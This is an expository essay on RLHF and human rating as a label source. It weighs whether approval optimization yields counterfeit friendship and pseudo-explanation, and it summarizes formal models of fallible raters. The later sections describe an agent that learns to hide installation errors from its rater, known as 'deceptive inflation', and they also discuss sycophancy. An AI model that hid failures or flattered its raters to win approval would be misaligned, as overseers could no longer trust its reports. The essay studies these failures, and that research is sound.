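# Human judgment as the label source for genuine and counterfeit goods

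## How human ratings become training labels

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models, programs that learn to predict text. Their developers then train them further in a stage called post-training, and human ratings are one of the main inputs. People compare or score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they liked. Ratings are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or kind answer. But some goods, such as friendship and understanding, have convincing imitations, and a system that learns about them from ratings may learn only what seems to people like friendship or understanding.

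Suppose a woman writes about her bad week to a friend and to a chatbot. Both reply warmly and mention that her father has been ill. The friend keeps worrying about her afterwards and would drive across town if things got worse. The chatbot's reply may comfort her just as much that night, but there may be no such concern behind it.

Or suppose a boy asks why the sky is blue. One answer is that air scatters the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long, red ones. If he follows it, he can work out things he was never told, such as why sunsets are red. Evening light has crossed more air, which has scattered most of the blue away. Another answer is that the sky reflects the sea. This is false, since the sky is blue over deserts too, but it is short and easy to picture, and it leaves him feeling that the matter is settled.

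The friend and the first answer supply a genuine good, which is something of value that has the features required to be that good. A counterfeit gives people the impression of a good but lacks a required feature, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The sea answer is a pseudo-explanation, which makes people feel they understand how something works without explaining how it works. Philosophers disagree about which features friendship or understanding requires and whether a chatbot could ever have them.

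### From a comparison to a trained system

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that developers collect preferences as a proxy because they cannot state precisely what people want from a model's answers. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

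Lambert describes the simplest complete version of the process in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. Developers first fine-tune the language model on example conversations so that it responds to instructions. The model then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. (A rater is anyone whose judgment of an output is recorded, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user.) Lambert's example is again the blue sky. One answer describes the scattering of blue light, the other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff", and the rater picks the first. The developers store the pair with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

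Those marks are labels, which specify what each training example counts as for the learning system. The label source is whoever or whatever supplies them. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one on the screen, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong.

The developers next fit a reward model, a model that predicts ratings and whose predictions then serve as the score in further training. It is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number for a whole answer. The formula that links these numbers to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

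$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

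Suppose a hundred raters compare the sea answer (A) with the scattering answer (B), and 75 of them prefer the sea. Fitting adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), called the loss, which is large when the model assigns a high probability to the answer the rater rejected. When the two scores are equal, the loss on every vote is about 0.69. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.4, the gap is 1.1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.1), or about 0.75, which matches the votes. The loss is then 0.29 on each vote for the sea and 1.39 on each vote for scattering, for an average of 0.56. This is almost exactly the minimum, which occurs when the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.0986. Because the loss depends on the raters' votes and not on which answer is correct, the best fit puts the false answer more than a point ahead of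 the true one.

The easiest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which means drawing N candidate answers to a prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. In a worked table in Lambert's lecture, four candidate answers to the first prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is kept. The answers to the fifth prompt score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so the last is kept by a narrow margin. Best-of-N doesn't change the model that produces the answers. In rejection sampling, developers also fine-tune that model on the selected answers, commonly after drawing 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, so that it learns to produce similar answers without a filter.

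Full RLHF puts reinforcement learning in place of the filter. The training adjusts the model π, step by step, to raise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and the first term is the average score. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref, and the developers choose its weight, β. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits, while a small one lets it chase the score further. Approval optimization is a convenient name for all these procedures, and for any other training or selection that pushes a system towards outputs people rate highly.

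### Who supplies the labels

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels, and states that the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on what the source of the labels could detect.

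Paid annotators work through data companies and follow detailed written instructions. Lambert describes an early interface at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which a worker talked with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale. The even number of points ruled out ties, and training used only which reply the worker preferred, not how strongly. A small contract for such data might cost $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Annotators judge from the conversation on the screen, even when the reply is advice whose consequences will fall on someone else.

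Users supply labels when they click a thumbs-up, give stars, or choose between two answers. Some companies train on these clicks, and others use them only to compare models. A user often knows things that an annotator does not, such as whether a recipe worked, though users usually rate the answer before they cook. Users also have a stake in the answer. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the replies. People who rate replies to their own opinions may reward agreement, which raises the concern of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

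A company can use engagement to label a chatbot's replies without asking anyone to rate them. It may treat a long conversation, or a user's return the next morning, as a sign that the replies were good, and a closed window as a sign that they were bad. Labels inferred from behaviour in this way are called pseudo-labels. They are easy to collect in large numbers, but they rest on the developer's assumption that a user who kept writing benefited from the replies. She may have kept writing because the replies helped, or because she was lonely or couldn't get a straight answer.

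Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that post-training has moved well past human feedback and often includes synthetic data that developers generate from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Anthropic's practice fits that description. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses its constitution, a public statement of the values it wants Claude to have, directly in training, for synthetic data and for ranking responses. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training as aimed at that constitution and states that it also uses crowd workers for "preference selection".

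*OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI also uses human raters, called AI trainers, to help test and improve its results. A longer form of the headline adds that they "cheated with AI". If so, some labels credited to humans are not human judgments. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

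Automatic checks have replaced human ratings where a right answer exists, as in mathematics or in code that must pass a test. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for example to judge which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Those examples closely resemble the boy's question and the woman's bad week, so the growth of automatic checking helps less with friendship and understanding than with most other things. AI feedback might help more. An AI judge with some knowledge of optics would reject the sea answer however many people liked it. It is less clear whether such a judge can tell support from the feeling of support, and its own training may have included human ratings.

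### The argument in five premises

The case against learning such goods from ratings has five premises:

1. Some goods depend on facts beyond appearance.
2. Raters mostly see appearance.
3. Some counterfeits therefore earn the label of the real thing.
4. A model fitted to the labels learns the raters' boundary between good and bad, mistakes included.
5. Optimization against that model seeks out whatever the boundary wrongly admits.

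If all five hold, approval optimization will tend to produce counterfeits, and stronger optimization will tend to produce more of them.

"Magical Categories", a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made an early, related argument. It criticized Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to use the happiness they recognize as the reward for more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky's main objection was that labelled examples do not determine a single concept. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and each way of sorting all of them into smiles and non-smiles is a different possible concept. A vast number of these concepts, including some that count a microscopic drawing of a smiling face as a smile, fit any realistic set of labelled photographs.

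That objection is now weaker in one respect, because current language models sort the microscopic drawing correctly. Critics take this as evidence that learning systems generalize from examples much more as people do than the essay allowed. The argument about counterfeits survives the criticism because it concerns errors in the labels themselves. The learner in the smile example extended correct labels wrongly, but the labels for the sea answer are already wrong, and a better learner will reproduce them more faithfully. Yudkowsky's second objection is closer to this problem. Even a machine with a flawless concept of a smile could fix people's faces in permanent smiles, since a smile is only the look of happiness.

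The first premise needs philosophical argument. An experiment can show that people who use a companion chatbot are less lonely, but it can show that they are friends with the chatbot only if someone has first said what friendship is.

Evidence on what raters see comes partly from the design of the rating task and partly from laboratory studies of human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a technical survey, warns that annotators work under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Some raters can check an explanation of why the sky is blue, though, because they are experts or take the care to look it up. Ratings are usually defended on the grounds that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This defence is good when raters can see an answer's quality by inspecting it, but weaker when the quality depends on what a student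 can do a week later.

Counterfeits earn the label only if raters' mistakes also lean in one direction. If the hundred raters had guessed, their votes would have split about evenly and the reward model would have scored the two answers about the same. Information would have been lost, but the model would not have been encouraged to mention the sea. *MIRI's AGI Ruin (2022)*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asserts that rater errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". This assertion needs supporting data for each good. Experiments on explanations can provide some by comparing how clear people find an explanation with what they learn from it, and trials of AI companionship can compare how connected people feel with how the companionship affects them.

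Because human raters make systematic errors, MIRI concludes, as the fourth premise states, that the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar but milder point, that the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using. For a perfect fit, this is close to a theorem. But real reward models fit imperfectly, and they are built from language models already trained on a great deal of text about what friends are like. Some of that knowledge might survive a few thousand misleading labels, or the labels might override it. We can use formal models to work out what follows from stated assumptions, and training experiments to find out which happens in practice.

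The same two kinds of evidence bear on the last premise, as do records from deployed systems. The penalty for drift limits how far training can move a model toward mislabelled answers, and optimization may produce the genuine good where that is the easiest way to produce something that looks genuine. Deployment records show what happened at scale but seldom why, because the companies don't release their training data. Lambert notes that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

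## Philosophical arguments on genuine friendship and understanding

The argument's first premise is that a person can lack a good even when everything about it seems right. This is obvious for some goods. A forged medical degree can look perfect even if its owner knows no medicine. Friendship and understanding are harder cases, because a person seems well placed to know whether she has a friend or understands something, and it is less clear what further fact could prove her wrong.

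### What friendship requires

Aristotle gives the classic account of friendship in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A friend wishes the other person well for that person's own sake. Aristotle remarks that it would be absurd to wish wine well, since anyone who hopes the wine will keep is hoping to drink it. Both friends must feel this goodwill, and each must know that the other feels it.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, give a modern version with three elements. Friends care about each other's good as an end in itself, they recognize and welcome that care, and they share part of their lives. Only the shared life is directly observable. The woman who wrote about her bad week can see that the chatbot answered and mentioned her father, but not whether anything cares how he is. If nothing does, there is no care for her to recognize either, so two of the three elements are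 missing even though her evening feels the same to her.

Many doubters argue only that a chatbot doesn't care about anyone. Lott and Hasselberger agree, but they argue that the user also fails to be a friend to the chatbot. To be its friend, she would have to want things to go well for it, for its own sake, and in their view software has no good of its own. Living things have needs that don't depend on anybody else's purposes, while an app has only the purposes of its makers and users. Lott and Hasselberger are arguing against, among others, the philosopher Nancy Jecker, who grants that robots don't like us back but thinks that one-sided affection for them can still be a kind of friendship. Their argument depends on the claim that only living things can have interests, so it would fail for any AI system that turned out to have some. A rater can confidently report her own affection for a chatbot,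 but that affection doesn't tell her whether the chatbot has interests of its own.

Aristotle sets a high standard for friendship, and other traditions set a lower one. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) contrasts his account with an Epicurean view, on which even a lopsided relationship has worth if it reduces fear and helps someone flourish, and with Confucian ethics, which values unequal ties such as those between parent and child. In *It’s Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Helen Ryland argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people could have some degree of it with social robots now. But Prvulovich (2025) notes in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, a prize-winning essay at Oxford, that Ryland still requires mutual goodwill. These views move or blur the line between friendship and its counterfeits, but even on these views, what appears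 on the screen doesn't show everything that matters. For example, a mentor who gives bad advice can greatly comfort a student without helping the student flourish.

### Relationships that run one way

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's 1956 paper "Mass Communication and Para-social Interaction" describes how radio and television performers seem to befriend their audiences. One of its examples is *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme whose host spoke to each listener as if he were her sweetheart. She received thousands of letters, some proposing marriage. A parasocial bond like this runs one way but feels mutual to the person who has it. Horton and Wohl called the intimacy an illusion because the relationship is "inevitably one-sided, and reciprocity between the two can only be suggested" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*).

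The media scholar Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, also identifies the lack of real reciprocity as the decisive difference between parasocial and ordinary relationships. Viewers can choose among the relationships programmes offer but can't change them, and performers have to guess how viewers are reacting. Hippel complains that later researchers turned the idea into something like a diagnosis. Horton and Wohl thought parasocial bonds were normal and usually supplemented other relationships, and they treated viewers with no other relationships as an extreme case. So a parasocial bond is not in itself evidence that someone is deluded or badly off.

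Chatbots fit Horton and Wohl's original description of one-sided relationships poorly. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that chatbots can "talk back", and *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports that a review by Liu similarly found modern chatbots too responsive and adaptive to fit the description. The host of *The Lonesome Gal* could neither answer a particular listener nor care about him, so it hardly mattered which of these made the relationship one-sided. A chatbot does answer, and its next sentence depends on what the woman wrote about her father. If the relationship is still one-sided, that is because the chatbot has no concern for her, and she can't infer this from a lack of replies, as a radio listener could. A rater reading the transcript has the same problem and can easily mistake the chatbot's responsiveness for concern.

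### False coins and robot dogs

Aristotle wrote that the victim of a false friend has more right to complain than the victim of a counterfeiter, because friendship is worth more than money. *False friends and false coinage* (Elder, 2016) applies the comparison to sociable robots. A coin can have the right weight and portrait and still be counterfeit, because the mint didn't issue it. A robot could likewise imitate a friend's warmth perfectly and still lack the concern that makes that warmth worth having.

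A forged coin that circulates forever undetected does everything money is for, which makes it an awkward comparison for false friendship. If friendship worked the same way, being accepted as genuine would be enough. But a bank usually refuses the coin eventually, and someone is left holding it. Similarly, a woman might need a friend to drive across town one night and find that she never had the friendship she was relying on.

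In her book on friendship and robots, Elder acknowledges that such robots bring real and measurable benefits, and she doesn't conclude that people should avoid them. Her chapter *Robot Friends for Autistic Children* responds to the objection that the value of friendship is subjective by appealing to the importance of developing social abilities. She thinks that careful design can reduce the danger. In a blog post, Elder (2016) praised the robot seal Paro because people rarely meet seals and so are unlikely to mistake it for a real one, whereas a realistic robot baby might more easily confuse geriatric patients.

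*The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) is more critical. Its main example is AIBO, a plastic robot dog that Sony promoted as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow argues that AIBO has no experiences, so it can't share any with its owner or love her. He also argues that the worth of an emotion depends on its object, so "grief" for a broken robot may be mere sentimentality. In his view, an owner could love the robot as people love dogs only if she believed, at some level, that it loved her back. The main benefits of robot pets would then depend on delusion, and Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He holds that designers do wrong if they intend the delusion, and may do wrong if they merely foresee it. He allows that these objections would not apply to a robot with a real personality.

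The step about belief is doubtful, because Sparrow concedes that owners will usually know their pet is a robot and so has to argue that the false belief is unconscious. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, rejects the charge of sentimentality by drawing on philosophical work about emotional responses to fiction. People cry over a death in a novel without believing that anyone has died, and an owner might play along with AIBO in much the same way.

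If Rodogno is right, a person who enjoys a chatbot as a sort of fiction makes no mistake when she gives it a thumbs-up. She means only that it was good company or a good story. If a developer takes her rating as a sign that the chatbot was a good friend, he labels a counterfeit friendship as genuine, even though she was not fooled.

### Whether performance is enough

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher defends robot friendship on two grounds. The more modest is that robots can offer friendships of pleasure or usefulness, which don't need mutual concern. A tennis partner who lies about his job and family is still fun to play with. The bolder is that robots might become friends in Aristotle's full sense. Danaher argues that nobody has direct access to another person's mind, so people can only use behaviour to judge whether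 a friend is sincere and shares their values. A robot that behaved equally well would meet the standard people apply to each other. Danaher defends this view at greater length in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), where, by Prvulovich's account, he holds that "certain consistent performances" are what satisfy the demand for mutuality and authenticity in ordinary friendships.

Prvulovich replies that people have evidence beyond the performance. A theatre audience doesn't conclude that convincing actors are in love, because it knows they are acting. People also know from their own case that human beings have feelings, and they know that a language model works by learning statistical patterns in text, which Prvulovich thinks is the wrong material for feelings. This last claim is open to dispute, since a description of neurons firing doesn't sound much like feeling either,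 but the point about actors still holds. Danaher's argument is also about evidence, and evidence for a thing is usually different from the thing, as a patient's pain is different from the words and behavior that tell doctors about it.

Suppose two penfriends, Ruth and Clara, have each written to a woman every week for ten years. Their letters are equally warm, and the woman couldn't say whose she likes better. Ruth writes because she is fond of her. Clara writes because the woman's brother secretly pays her to, and she feels nothing when the replies arrive. If the woman found out, she would probably think that Clara had never been her friend.

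Danaher could fairly answer that the payments are behaviour too, so the two performances were never quite alike. We can change the case so that Clara would keep writing without the money, drive across town, and do everything else Ruth would do, still without feeling anything. Many people will now be less sure that Clara isn't a friend, and some will start to doubt that she feels nothing. So part of the original reaction was about what Clara would do in situations that hadn't come up. Whatever is left is about inner concern, which is what Danaher and his critics really disagree about.

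They don't need to settle it for labelling. Danaher asks for consistent performances, and the conditions for full friendship in his IEET essay include honesty and interaction in many different circumstances. An annotator who chooses between two replies sees a few lines of one conversation. Ruth's letter and Clara's would get the same rating even if Clara were going to disappear when the money stopped. So even on Danaher's account, which is favourable to robots, whether someone is a friend depends on facts that the rater hasn't seen.

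### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Many philosophers treat understanding as a grasp of how things depend on one another. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A boy who understands why the sky is blue can say what would happen if sunlight crossed more air, or none, as on the Moon, where the sky is black even in daytime. The abilities Alison Hills describes in "Understanding Why" (2016) include explaining the matter in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case, which a boy can't do if he has only memorized a sentence about scattering.

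The answer about the sea gives the boy a dependence to reason with, but the wrong one. A true answer can also leave him no better off. Suppose someone tells him that the sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, and he goes away pleased with the phrase but unable to answer a single new question. An AI judge that knew enough to reject the sea answer might well accept this one. Whether the boy understands depends on him as well as on the answer, so the same words can be a good explanation for a physics student and a pseudo-explanation for him.

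Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood understanding can tolerate. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that deliberate simplifications, such as a gas whose molecules take up no space, can help people understand real gases. Her view gives little support to the sea answer, though. The simplified gas behaves enough like a real one for a student to get roughly the right results over a wide range of conditions, while the sea answer goes wrong as soon as the boy travels inland.

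J. D. Trout argued in "Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding" (2002) that people's feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have. He traced much of the feeling to two familiar biases. Overconfidence makes people surer than their record justifies. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look inevitable once people know about it, so almost any story leading up to it seems to explain it. An explanation can be good without producing the feeling. Doctors who blamed fevers on an imbalance of the four humours presumably had the feeling, even though their explanation was bad. Psychologists have measured how badly people misjudge their own understanding, but Trout's warning applies wherever the feeling is the only evidence.

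In "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people use a sense of clarity to decide when they have looked into a matter enough. This is usually sensible, but if an account feels clearer than it ought to, people will stop before they reach its flaws. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use to measure value. Real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and explain them to others, so a manipulator needs to create that sense of ease. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest explainer, who has to make the account accurate as well as easy.

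Nguyen was thinking mainly of people who set out to manipulate others, but approval optimization could produce the same result without anyone intending it. If raters prefer answers that give them a feeling of understanding, the reward model will give high scores to whatever produces that feeling. The raters are also unlikely to correct the error, since the feeling led them to stop checking.

Still, the feeling can't be worthless, or people would get very little from thinking things over. Its best defence is that correction can train it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) that an intuition deserves trust when the person has had long practice, with clear feedback, in an environment regular enough to learn. By that standard, a physics teacher who has watched hundreds of pupils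 try to use an explanation has some right to trust her sense that it is clear. The boy does not, and neither does an annotator who rates an answer and moves on without learning whether anybody could use it. Ten years of such work would not help, because the annotator would never hear about the mistakes.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that people care about more than how things seem. He imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that she believed she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was actually floating in a tank. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life. He argued that people want to do certain things, be a certain sort of person, and have contact with a reality that nobody has made for them, and that just having the experience of all this would not be enough.

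In Sparrow's version, a family connects its grandparents to a simulator that fills their days with dances and skiing, while in reality they lie in a drab nursing-home room with hardly any visitors. Sparrow thinks that few people would accept this, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay. But the case mixes several worries. The family has deceived the grandparents, at least at first, and has saved itself the trouble of visiting. Someone could object to all of that while believing that only pleasant experience is good for the grandparents.

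Reactions to Nozick's own case are less stable than he supposed. In "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in Nozick's machine and could choose to leave. When their real life was that of a prisoner, 87% chose to stay. When they learned only that their real life was very different, 46% stayed, and when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half stayed. If people refuse to plug in because they strongly prefer reality, more of the students should have chosen to leave. De Brigard suggests that people are attached to whatever life they already have, which would explain both why they refuse to enter the machine and why they are reluctant to leave it.

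These results weaken the case that contact with reality matters a great deal to people. They weaken the premise about counterfeits less, because whether something is a friend is a separate question from how much it matters to have one. A student who would happily stay in the machine can agree that the friends she has made there are not real, since she may just think that having real friends matters less than people suppose.

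### When the experience is the good

Some goods may have no counterfeits at all. Suppose the woman says that the chatbot's reply soothed her. It would make no sense to answer that it only seemed to soothe her, because feeling soothed is all there is to it. The same goes for amusement, and for a pleasant hour's distraction, and these are a large part of what people want from a chatbot in the evening. For such goods her rating is about as authoritative as evidence gets, and training on it would aim at the right target. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, would go further and say that friendship and understanding matter only for the experiences they bring. (Even a hedonist has a reason to avoid false friends, who may make the following years less pleasant.)

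I would be a mistake, though, to extend this authority to every rating of a comforting reply.

The woman is an authority on her own comfort, while an annotator who reads the exchange later can only guess at it. But her rating records only how she feels when she gives it. A developer can't learn from it how she will feel on Sunday, or how she would have felt if she had phoned her friend. Comfort also often depends on a belief. If the chatbot calmed her by telling her that her father's test results sounded fine, she wanted the results to actually be fine, and she would not be grateful for the calm if they weren't. Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed, which would make her rating that night provisional even on the question of her own comfort.

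The goods discussed so far differ in what has to be true for the woman to have them:

| Good | Her own experience | The other party | The wider world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Nearly everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Feeling comforted | Nearly everything | Nothing, though her beliefs about the other party may cause the feeling | Nothing |
| Sound reassurance | She must feel reassured | Very little | Her father's results must really be fine |
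| Shared experience | She must have the experience | The companion must have it too | There must be something to share |
| Friendship, on Aristotle's account | She must recognize the other's care | The friend must care about her for her own sake | They must share some of their lives |
| Understanding | A feeling of clarity is neither necessary nor enough | Nothing, since a book will do | Things must depend on one another roughly as she thinks |

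A user's rating is good evidence of amusement and comfort. For reassurance and understanding, it must be combined with a check on the facts or on what she can now do, which is often possible. Friendship is the hardest to check because so much of it depends on the other party. A single thumbs-up may also cover several of these goods at once. If she clicks it because she feels comforted, the label doesn't distinguish the comfort, which she certainly had, from the friendship, which she may not have had.

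Conceptual arguments can't show how often people are fooled. Nozick stipulates that the person in the tank can't tell the difference, and the story of the two penfriends relies on the same stipulation. Neither case is evidence that real raters often meet imitations this good, or that they prefer them to genuine ones. Sparrow could only guess how many owners had illusions about their robot dogs. About 90,000 people had bought an AIBO when he wrote, and he suspected most of them thought they were buying a cool toy.

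## Formal models of fallible raters and cheap counterfeits

Counterfeits can spoil training even if they rarely fool raters. How often they must fool raters to do so depends on what the raters can see, how common counterfeits are among the outputs they judge, and how much easier a counterfeit is to produce than the real thing. Simple mathematical models show how these factors combine.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

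*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models what RLHF does when raters judge from an incomplete record. It introduces the model with the example of ChatGPT searching the web, where the user who gives the answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the pages it drew on.

The model starts with an episode s, which is everything that happened, including the parts nobody saw. Its true value, G(s), is the score the rater would give if she had seen all of it. What she sees is a record O(s), such as a transcript or a log file, and several different episodes can leave the same record. She therefore forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each episode that might lie behind the record, and she scores the record by the average value of those episodes:

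$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Suppose a record could have come from a good episode worth 10 or a bad one worth 0, and the rater thinks the good one is 80% likely. She gives the record an 8 either way, which is two points too low for the good episode and eight too high for the bad one.

Her choices between two records follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these scores. Standard RLHF fits the reward model as though she had seen both episodes in full, so even with unlimited data the reward model learns G_obs (up to an irrelevant constant) rather than G. Reinforcement learning then raises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the episodes the system produces, but the developers wanted to raise J, the average of G.

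The gap between the two comes from the rater's mistakes. Let E⁺ be the amount by which she overestimates an episode, or zero if she doesn't, and E⁻ the amount by which she underestimates it. With bars for averages over everything a system does under policy π (its rule for choosing actions),

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

The paper's main theorem has a short proof if the same events always leave the same record. When neither the truly best policy nor the best-looking one is best by both standards, switching from the first to the second lowers J and raises J_obs, which increases the left side of the equation. The right side must then increase too, so overestimates must rise or underestimates must fall.

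Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where overestimates rise along with the apparent value, because the system looks better than it is. They call it overjustification when underestimates fall and the true value falls too, because the system gives up too much true value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who could report the week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour-long meeting on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

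### An installation that hides its errors

In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on such cards. The rater sees only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages.

The driver is worth 1 point, and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more because the rater would mind. The totals are therefore 1 for stopping after the driver, 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one. Stopping and hiding a failure leave the same log, which contains a line about the driver and nothing about CUDA.

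Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that a rater who sees the silent log thinks there is a 50% chance that it conceals a failure. She would score the log 1 if it concealed no failure and −5 if it did, so she gives it the average, −2, which is two points higher than the −4 she gives an honest error message. Installing openly is worth 3.5 on average, and her scores match that. Installing with errors hidden is worth only 3 on average but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

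The rater in this example already suspects a trick half the time, so she isn't especially naive. With these values, hiding errors scores higher unless her suspicion exceeds five sixths (about 83%). She would do better if she knew what training had done to the agent. An agent that has learned to hide errors never stops early, so every silent log then means there was a failure, and she should score it at −5. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaved would give correct feedback on average, but they regard such a rater as unrealistic.

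More suspicion can also make things worse. Suppose that CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so that the agent ought to stop, and that the rater thinks 90% of silent logs conceal a failure. Stopping now looks terrible to her, and RLHF selects an open attempt that will probably fail:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
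|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of real value to avoid looking as if it cheated. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, ordinary RLHF never trains the agent to stop, however suspicious the rater is. Hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping, because it leaves the same log as stopping when the installation fails and a much better one when it works.

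In a companion example, silence in the log has the opposite meaning. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a numerical package that normally installs without leaving a message. A rater who sees nothing about NumPy has to guess whether it installed. If she is 90% sure that it did and the true chance of success is one half, RLHF selects an agent that doesn't attempt the installation, and she overestimates its work by 4.5 points. If she is only 10% sure, RLHF selects an agent that fills the log with detail she would prefer not to read.

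Lang and colleagues checked both examples by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices. They did this ten times in each of the main settings, and all the runs within a setting produced the same behaviour. These runs confirm the algebra, but they can't show that people hold such beliefs. Raters in the model also reason better than real people, who don't compute averages over everything that might have happened.

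The trusting rater's mistake is easy to recognize in friendship. Someone who reads a chatbot's warm reply may assume there is concern behind it, just as the rater assumed that NumPy was there. Overjustification also has counterparts. A companion might keep declaring how much it cares when the woman wants to talk about her father, and an explanation might include so many steps that the boy can't follow it.

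### Correcting for what raters believe

If a rater scores what she thinks happened, a developer who knew what she thought could apply the score to that event instead of the actual one. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In an early experiment they describe, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because they thought it was holding it. A developer who knew this could treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good and give the hand no credit for being in front of the ball.

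Lang and Forré describe each episode by a list of features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security hole. The episode's true value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes that feature. The rater's score is the same sum over the features she believes the episode has. The model also covers a rater who sees everything on the screen but doesn't understand it, which is the usual problem with explanations.

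To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a rater values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. She reads a program that works but has a hole she doesn't notice, and gives it a 2. A learner that knows she noticed only the working code can infer that working code is worth 2. It can't infer anything about security holes, since +5 would fit her score as well as −5. If she then sees another working program and does notice its hole, she gives it a −3. The learner can now infer that holes are worth −5 and correct the first program's score to −3.

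A rater can make mistakes and still supply enough information, as long as she notices each kind of flaw that matters at least some of the time. This condition is hard to meet for friendship. If transcripts never reveal whether anyone cares, raters' scores are consistent with caring having any value, even a negative one. Raters would need some cases like that of Clara, the paid penfriend, where they learn about the money.

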